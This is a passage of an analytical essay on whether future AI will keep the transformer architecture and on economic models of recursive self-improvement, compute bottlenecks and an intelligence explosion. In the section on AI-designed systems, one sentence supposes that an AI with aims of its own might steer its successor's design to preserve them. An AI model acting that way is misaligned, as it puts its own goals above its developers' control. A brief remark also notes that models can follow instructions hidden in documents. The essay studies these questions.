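| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, the shares compare their logarithms: log 352 divided by log 3,360 is 0.72.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated a much smaller benefit from the transformer, equivalent to a sevenfold increase in computing power, or about 20% of the total gain over nine years. It based this on 103 transformers and 127 other models from the published record. But it warned that the estimate could be too low if the transformer had made it easier to use more computing power effectively. The growing gap that Gundlach and colleagues found is an effect of that kind.

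The 72% is uncertain. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million weights, so the figure for 2023 is a very long extrapolation. Nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as transformers, and better tuning might narrow the gap between the two. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test changes in training data, and their total falls short of the 22,000-fold gain that others have estimated. Their analysis ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of progress.

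If progress in architecture comes in rare jumps separated by long periods of small refinements, the next jump is hard to date. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for events with little history, gives a crude estimate. Nothing has replaced the transformer in the nine years since 2017, so the rule gives a probability of 10/(10 + m) that nothing will replace it in the next m years. That is 83% for two years and 50% for ten. The two-year figure is probably too low, because the rule doesn't account for the money and chips already committed to transformers. The ten-year figure could be too high if AI makes research much faster.

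### The first AGI

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academic researchers. Of these, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A researcher who expects AGI to be a transformer that keeps learning after its release could also have answered "unlikely", so the answers don't measure whether respondents think neural networks are a dead end, though people often cite them as evidence of this. The survey also predates most of the benchmark gains of 2025 and 2026.

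Genewein and colleagues wrote in 2026 of a "relatively broad consensus" that the present recipe is insufficient for AGI, though they cite no survey to support this. The recipe is to train a large transformer on human data, adjust it, freeze its weights, and let it reason and use tools. They say it lacks a much longer working memory, continual learning, and the ability to make sound decisions in interactive settings. They consider adding these an evolution of the present approach, and reserve "paradigm shift" for completely new architectures or training procedures. They think the present approach may well reach AGI by adding parts instead of replacing them.

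Models are already gaining one of those missing abilities, which is to perform well in interactive settings. Genewein and colleagues base their claim that models struggle in such settings on studies from 2025. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1%. In September, the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard scaffold. It also reported 99.9% for the same network, with no change to its architecture, in a scaffold with features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context.

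Other weaknesses may be harder to fix by adding parts. A network that learns to predict text well has to adapt to whatever it reads, which may be why a model can end up following instructions hidden in a document. Training text also doesn't mark which of its statements are uncertain, which may be one reason models invent facts. Genewein and colleagues say such problems have shrunk with each generation but could still require major changes.

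Genewein and colleagues' most ambitious objection is an "abstraction barrier", an idea from their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Suppose someone trained a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but the text contained only the science known before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. If they are right, a model trained on human writing may be limited to recombining human concepts.

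Nobody has run this experiment, and it may not isolate the effect of the architecture. Relativity took generations of people with telescopes, clocks and laboratories, so a brilliant person in 1650 couldn't have arrived at it from books either. Genewein and colleagues suggest learning through interaction with the physical world as a remedy, but this would change the training and the data, not necessarily the network.

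Forecasts for the first AGI are much less confident than those for 2027. Manifold's market *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood at 44% in February 2026. Its definition of a transformer includes linear attention, so Qwen3.5 would count even though only a quarter of the layers in its 27-billion-weight version use full attention. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, betting on a new architecture "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs". His company would profit from finding one, but he also has a great deal invested in the existing design.

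Both forecasts allow for AGI built on neural networks. LSTMs, LeCun's world models and most proposed brain-like learners are all neural networks. To abandon neural networks, engineers would have to drop learned connection strengths, perhaps in favour of programs that search for proofs or write explicit rules. No such system can do nearly as wide a range of tasks as language models. The main argument for abandoning neural networks is that today's networks need enormous amounts of data, but a different training method might fix that too.

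### Systems designed by other AI

An AI that designs most of its successor could choose an architecture nobody has tried. People favour designs they can understand, explain to colleagues and finish within a career, but an AI might not be limited to those. Even Genewein and colleagues, who think smooth progress is possible, say it is unclear whether superintelligence would be based on neural networks.

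So far, AI systems that design architectures have stayed close to human designs. About half the design components that ASI-Arch used came from human papers, and the GPT-6 Astra agents that searched for better linear attention started from a human design. But in both projects people chose the kind of network to improve, so the results are weak evidence of what a system with more freedom would choose.

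Such a system would still inherit chips, data and software from its makers. Chips would constrain it longest, because new ones take years to develop. The data would push it towards designs that learn well from text, at least until it could generate enough experience in simulations. Software would constrain it least, because AI could make it routine to rewrite the tools for a new architecture, a job that might deter a human team. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 project that used AI to translate Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks.

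An AI could also do the tuning that an unfamiliar architecture needs before it performs well. Researchers took years to find the best way to scale transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues expect that other architectures might need similar effort. Today, researchers often compare alternative architectures with transformers that have been tuned more thoroughly.

Even a very capable designer would still be constrained by the need for experiments. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some designs could do worse than existing ones in small tests but better at full size. A search that rejects designs based on tests at 20 million weights, as ASI-Arch did, would miss them. The transformer would have passed, because it beat the LSTM even in small tests, but the next big improvement may not show its advantage at that size.

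The designer of a future system may not have the final say on its architecture. A company could insist on a design its staff can inspect, as Google's engineers did when they preferred AlphaEvolve's readable formula to a neural network. An AI with aims of its own might avoid a new architecture because its successor might not share them.

Uncertainty about architecture grows with every generation. If each generation has an 80% chance of keeping its predecessor's basic architecture, there is about a 33% chance that the next five all keep today's. By then AI may also have designed the chips and generated most of the data, so even an inherited architecture would be less useful for predicting what those systems are like.

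### Claims that don't depend on the architecture

Some statements about future AI do not depend on its architecture, because they are true of any software that runs on digital chips. Others are true only of neural networks, or of one kind of neural network.

| Claim | What it holds for |
|---|---|
| Operators can copy, pause and restore it exactly | Any digital system |
| Developers can test a change on a copy and undo it | Any digital system |
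| It can move to another computer | Any digital system, if the new machine has enough memory and speed |
| Better chips take years to arrive | Any system that needs newly designed chips |
| Copies can pool what they learn by averaging their slopes | Neural networks with the same architecture and closely matching weights |
| What it has learned is a list of numbers that nobody can read | Neural networks, including brain-like ones, and emulated brains |
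| New training can overwrite old knowledge | Mainly neural networks, which store many skills in the same weights |
| A new design needs months of training | Today's largest neural networks |
| It can take in a book in seconds | Transformers and other networks that read many tokens at once |

The last row differs even between neural networks. An LSTM has to finish one token before it can start the next, so it would read a long book far more slowly than a transformer of similar size on the same chips. Genewein and colleagues, however, list fast reading among the advantages of digital intelligence in general.

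A system without neural networks could still be hard to understand. An evolved program with millions of lines and no comments could be as hard to follow as a list of weights, even though every line is in a known programming language. A provable self-modifier would at least come with a proof for each change, but a computer might verify a billion-step proof that explains nothing to a person.

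## How architecture and hardware set the pace of self-improvement

Economists model self-improvement in much the same way whether the system is a transformer, a brain-like learner or an emulated brain. The design matters because it changes the model's inputs: how much each improvement helps with the next, how much experiments cost and how long a new version takes to arrive.

### The standard growth model

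Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful work a system gets from a given amount of computing, and let C be the stock of chips. If AI does all the research, doubling either one doubles the number of artificial researchers, so research effort is proportional to A × C. The model then says that

(dA/dt)/A = k (AC)^λ A^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of A, and k is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, software that is four times as efficient takes twice the work to improve by another 1%.

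With C fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β exceeds 1. The ratio r is the returns to research, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

The table shows what happens if β is 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes six months.

| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a 1,024-fold gain) |
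|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11.2 months | 84 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 3.2 months | 45 months |
| 2.0 | 8 days | 20 months |

In the last two rows, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, about seven and a half years for r = 1.2 and under two years for r = 2. This is hyperbolic growth, which mathematicians call a singularity. Nothing physical becomes infinite, and Genewein and colleagues note that in natural systems friction usually bends such a curve into an S shape long before then. The model is more useful for showing whether growth is speeding up or slowing down than for predicting where it ends.

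Progress can still be fast when r is slightly below 1. In the first row, software becomes a thousand times as efficient in seven years with no new chips.

In practice, the stock of chips also grows, by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If r is below 1, software efficiency eventually grows at a steady rate, doubling r/(1 − r) times each time the stock of chips doubles. It doubles once if r = 0.5 and four times if r = 0.8.

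### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from history. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the ratio of their growth rates, measured in doublings. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. But they also list estimates of software progress that differ widely. If effort triples each year, those estimates imply the following:

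| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, an older estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Research effort is no easier to measure, because it combines staff, experiments and the computing that AI assistants use, and companies don't publish what they spend on each. Cunningham and colleagues also note that OpenAI's internal use of coding models grew 100-fold in six months as a share of its research computing. A sudden change like that breaks the assumption of steady growth.

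Published estimates of r therefore vary widely. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of about 1.2, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Daniel Eth and Davidson had earlier reviewed the evidence and judged it plausible that software alone could drive an intelligence explosion.

Much of that evidence comes from other kinds of software. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, few programs have detailed records of both effort and progress. The chess program Stockfish is an exception, with an estimated r of about 0.8. The estimate for image recognition was about 1.4. It isn't obvious that either figure applies to language models.

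Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, developed several ways to estimate returns to research and concluded that statistical techniques can't overcome the basic problems of measurement and of choosing the right model. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found suggestive but very uncertain evidence of increasing returns and recommended experiments to test the question directly.

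Even a good estimate for software would cover only one part of the economy. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add two feedback loops. Progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, which can happen even if software's own r is below 1. In a simple simulation that assumes current trends continue, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years.

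### When chips cap progress

AI research needs experiments as well as thinking, and experiments need chips, so a million brilliant researchers who share one computer may not get much further than a hundred. The standard model leaves out this limit. In that model, thinking alone is enough to produce better software.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, for example through better designs and a better choice of what to test. If it is below 1, each input is of little use without the other. Suppose that experiments and thinking start at one unit each and count equally. With the number of experiments fixed, effective research effort changes as follows:

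| Amount of thinking | Effort if σ = 2 | Effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,500 | Just under 2 |

In the right-hand column, effort can at most double. An explosion on fixed chips would then require each idea to make the next one easier to find, and in that case a fixed team of human researchers could have set off an explosion.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If companies can easily replace people with computing, they should have bought far more computing per employee, and they did. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, well above 1.

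The result reverses if researchers need experiments close to the size of the best models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even as computing got cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

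Neither figure deserves much confidence. The data contain 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly record of research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. This in effect fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its 2024 research computing on experiments and 10% on final training runs. The two sources may define training differently, but taken at face value, their ratios of experimental to training computing differ by a factor of 27.

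An AI could loosen this limit by learning more from small experiments. If a laboratory can predict a large model's behaviour from one a thousandth the size, it can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would take. Whitfill and Wu treat this ability as fixed. In the search for linear attention, however, rankings changed between small and large models, which suggests the ability can be improved. A design that behaved the same way at every size would improve it a great deal. Making training more efficient doesn't help by itself if the laboratory responds by training a bigger model, because the experiments then have to grow too.

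Chips could also cap progress in a second way. Some of the best ideas in AI pay off only in large models, as the widening gap between LSTMs and transformers showed. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

T is the amount of computing used for training. If T is 100, raising software efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but any further gain in efficiency does nothing until T grows. However, researchers may have found mostly ideas whose gains depend on more computing because they expected computing to keep growing. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for ideas that work with a fixed amount of computing.

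### How many researchers can work at once

The standard model also assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, however many there already are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) thinks this is implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try a change and see the result before they know what to try next.

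AI research has the same problem. A training run is a long series of steps, and each needs the result of the one before. More chips allow more runs side by side, but only faster chips or better methods make one run finish sooner. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating one another and combine what they find. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology" and treats useful effort as limited by whichever is scarcer, that technology or the researchers.

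What follows depends on how quickly the technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the number of artificial researchers, the standard result holds.
- If it improves more slowly than their number but faster than software in general, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If it improves only enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely.

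Digital researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy starts with all of its predecessor's knowledge. But identical copies also share blind spots, and Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers will eventually be able to make teams of AIs more varied than human teams. An architecture that takes little compute to retrain in different directions would therefore raise λ, which would raise r.

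Nobody has measured this limit. Trammell proposes testing when extra agents stop helping by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same fixed time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently.

### How turnaround time changes the pace

Even when r is high, an improvement can't help with the next one until it is part of a working system. The growth equation omits this delay.

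Suppose a system goes through ten generations. Designing the first takes six months, and each generation halves the design time of the next. The design times (six months, three months, six weeks and so on) add up to almost exactly 12 months. The total time is those 12 months plus ten turnaround times, one for each generation.

| Turnaround time | First generation | Tenth generation | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
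| One day, for a scaffold edit | 6 months | 1.4 days | 12 months |
| Three months, for a training run | 9 months | 3 months | 42 months |
| Two years, for a new chip | 30 months | 24 months | 252 months |

The designer improves by the same amount in every row, and by the tenth generation it finishes its work in less than nine hours. In the first row, this makes the tenth generation about 135 times as fast as the first. Generations that need a training run end up only three times as fast, and new chips arrive just 20% sooner. By Amdahl's law, the steps that the designer doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole generation can get.

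The example assumes that every generation brings an equal gain, which is unrealistic. A new prompt or tool usually brings a smaller gain than a new network, and scaffold edits tend to stop helping eventually if the weights stay fixed. If each edit cut the design time by 5% instead of half, ten of them would take about 48 months, longer than the ten training runs. The gains would also shrink over time in all three cases, since the easiest improvements come first.

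Delays aren't completely fixed either. A laboratory can design its next model while the current one is still training, and a more efficient method can shorten the run. But laboratories have mostly used better methods to train stronger models rather than to finish sooner.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adapts a framework from the study of epidemics to describe both the strength of the self-improvement loop and the length of each cycle. Its "reproduction number" is above 1 when a small improvement in one development cycle leads to a larger one in the next, and below 1 when it leads to a smaller one. At 1.5, an extra 1% gain would grow to about 5% after four cycles, which would take one year with three-month cycles and eight years with two-year cycles. With two-year cycles, improvements would be compounding long before anyone could see it in the data.

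### Spurts and sudden jumps

Progress can also speed up for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and expect it because AI helps with some parts of research far more than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost 50 units, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second process ten times cheaper cuts the total from 100 to 55. Making it free cuts the total to 50, which can't fall further until AI can improve the first process too.

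Some parts also have little room to improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest boosts in work that a computer can check with little compute, such as tuning code, and smaller ones in the design of architectures, where a proper test takes a lot of compute. The result could be a system that improves much more at programming and mathematics than at anything else.

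A lasting jump is more likely to come from a system that can take over tasks people used to do than from one that is only cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two effects. In its model, a 1% advance in technology raises the research that AI can do on each chip by η% and cuts the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. Suppose that share starts at 40%. If μ is zero, doubling the level of technology leaves it at 40%, and human work still limits the pace of research no matter how many AI researchers are added. If μ is 0.5, the share falls to 28%.

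The table applies all this to designs that researchers have built or proposed. Its entries are judgements, and those for unbuilt designs are little more than guesses.

| Design | Effect on r | Limit from chips | Turnaround time | Chance of a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the scaffold | Falls as the model nears what its weights allow | Weak, since most tests are cheap | Minutes to hours | Low, though short spurts are likely |
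| Editing weights directly | Low so far, since edits made models no better at editing | Weak | Hours to days | Low |
| Training a new network | Around 1, but very uncertain | Strong if only large experiments are informative | Weeks to months | Moderate, mainly from a new architecture |
| Evolutionary search | Low, since each gain takes many tests | Very strong for large networks | Minutes for small programs | Low, apart from a rare lucky find |
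| Provable self-modifier | Unknown, and useful proofs are rare | Strong, because searching for proofs takes so much computing | Immediate once it has a proof | Very low |
| Brain-like learner | Possibly high | Weak if a gaming card is enough | Perhaps two weeks | The highest, if Byrnes is right |
| Emulated brain | Low at first, because nobody knows how to improve it | Strong, at a thousand or more chips per mind | Almost nothing to copy, months to test a redesign | Moderate, from numbers and speed |
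| Analog hardware | Lower if copies can't pool what they learn | Weaker if it saves power | Years to develop | Low |
| Better digital chips | Little direct effect | Weaker with each generation | Two years or more | Low |

Brain-like learners and emulated brains could both appear suddenly, for different reasons. An emulation would add many workers of human ability at once, so it would raise η more than μ. With a brain-like learner, a single insight into the core algorithm could improve everything that runs on it. If such a learner first worked only on the largest clusters, as Byrnes's critics expect, chips would again strongly limit the pace of self-improvement.

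Language models fall between these extremes. Their scaffolds change within hours, but the larger gains have mostly needed new weights. This suggests they would improve in rapid bursts separated by training runs, with chips setting the pace over several years.

### How the model fits the evidence so far

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most careful attempt to find out whether the loop already sustains itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. An acceleration is self-sustaining if

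r × (growth in research effort per point) × (points gained from better software) > 1

They put r at 1. From Epoch's data they estimate the last term at 6.5, which means that doubling software efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 alone would have to make research about 15% more productive.

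To estimate the actual productivity gain per point, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time found no clear benefit from AI for programmers. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is less than the loop requires.

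At a gain of 9% per point, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by just under half. The standard model assumes research effort would double, because it supposes AI already does all the work. Today's laboratories are therefore some way from the model's conditions.

The conclusion is sensitive to r. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate, then r is about 2.1, the threshold drops to around 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. But the fourfold gain is almost certainly too high, since it comes from people's impressions of their own work and covers only the tasks they do themselves. If the true gain were twofold, the figure would be about 4% a point, below even the 7% threshold.

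Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is getting stronger, which an average over 16 points would not show. They cite an Anthropic test of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. But they also count at least 20 data-centre projects that American developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, and having fewer data centres would reduce the number of experiments.

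The figures for Anthropic as a whole are consistent with this. If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling in pace that METR's commissioned report estimated, then AI made progress about 1.8 times as fast, which agrees with Anthropic's own estimate of less than a doubling.

A pace 1.8 times the old one is a large change, but it doesn't show that r exceeds 1, because adding many AI assistants to a human team raises the pace whatever r is. The test is whether the pace keeps rising afterwards while staff and chips stay the same, and at Anthropic both changed.

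The quality of the evidence is another problem. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR judged that a staff survey had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and its earlier work had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. It also objected that the report's argument did not account for a substantial acceleration before research is fully automated. The simplest form of the growth model has the same gap because it begins when AI takes over research completely.

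### Thorstad's objection and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth. He says sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim, and its defenders haven't given it extraordinary support. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that any process speeds up only until it meets a bottleneck, and that physics limits how far hardware can improve. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear progress, for instance in chess ratings and weather forecasts.

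His point about ideas draws on a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), which found that keeping up the usual growth in chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is strong evidence that β is above zero, but the model already allows for that. An 18-fold increase is about 4.2 doublings of effort, and chip density doubled around 21 times in the same four decades, so r is about 5. Ideas can get much harder to find and still come quickly enough for growth to accelerate, provided the improvements feed back into research. Better chips fed back into research only weakly, since people still did the research.

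Bottlenecks are a more serious difficulty. Davidson and colleagues answer that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. This is true in their model, but the disagreement is then about how fast AI will take them over. Their answer also doesn't help if the bottleneck is experiments, which even unlimited automated thinking may not be able to replace.

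The reply to Thorstad's examples of linear progress is partly mathematical. If software efficiency grew hyperbolically, its logarithm would also accelerate, and so would an ability that gained only one point each time efficiency doubled. But that acceleration would be much weaker and would appear only close to the point where friction takes over. The examples also depend on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with each 400 points multiplying the expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in the rating means exponential growth in the odds.

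Thorstad's objections are strongest against growth that continues without limit. Most of them don't rule out an S-shaped curve, which could still be very steep in the middle. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows where friction would begin to slow the automation of AI research. If friction began only after ten doublings of software efficiency, a company could run a thousand artificial researchers for what one costs today.
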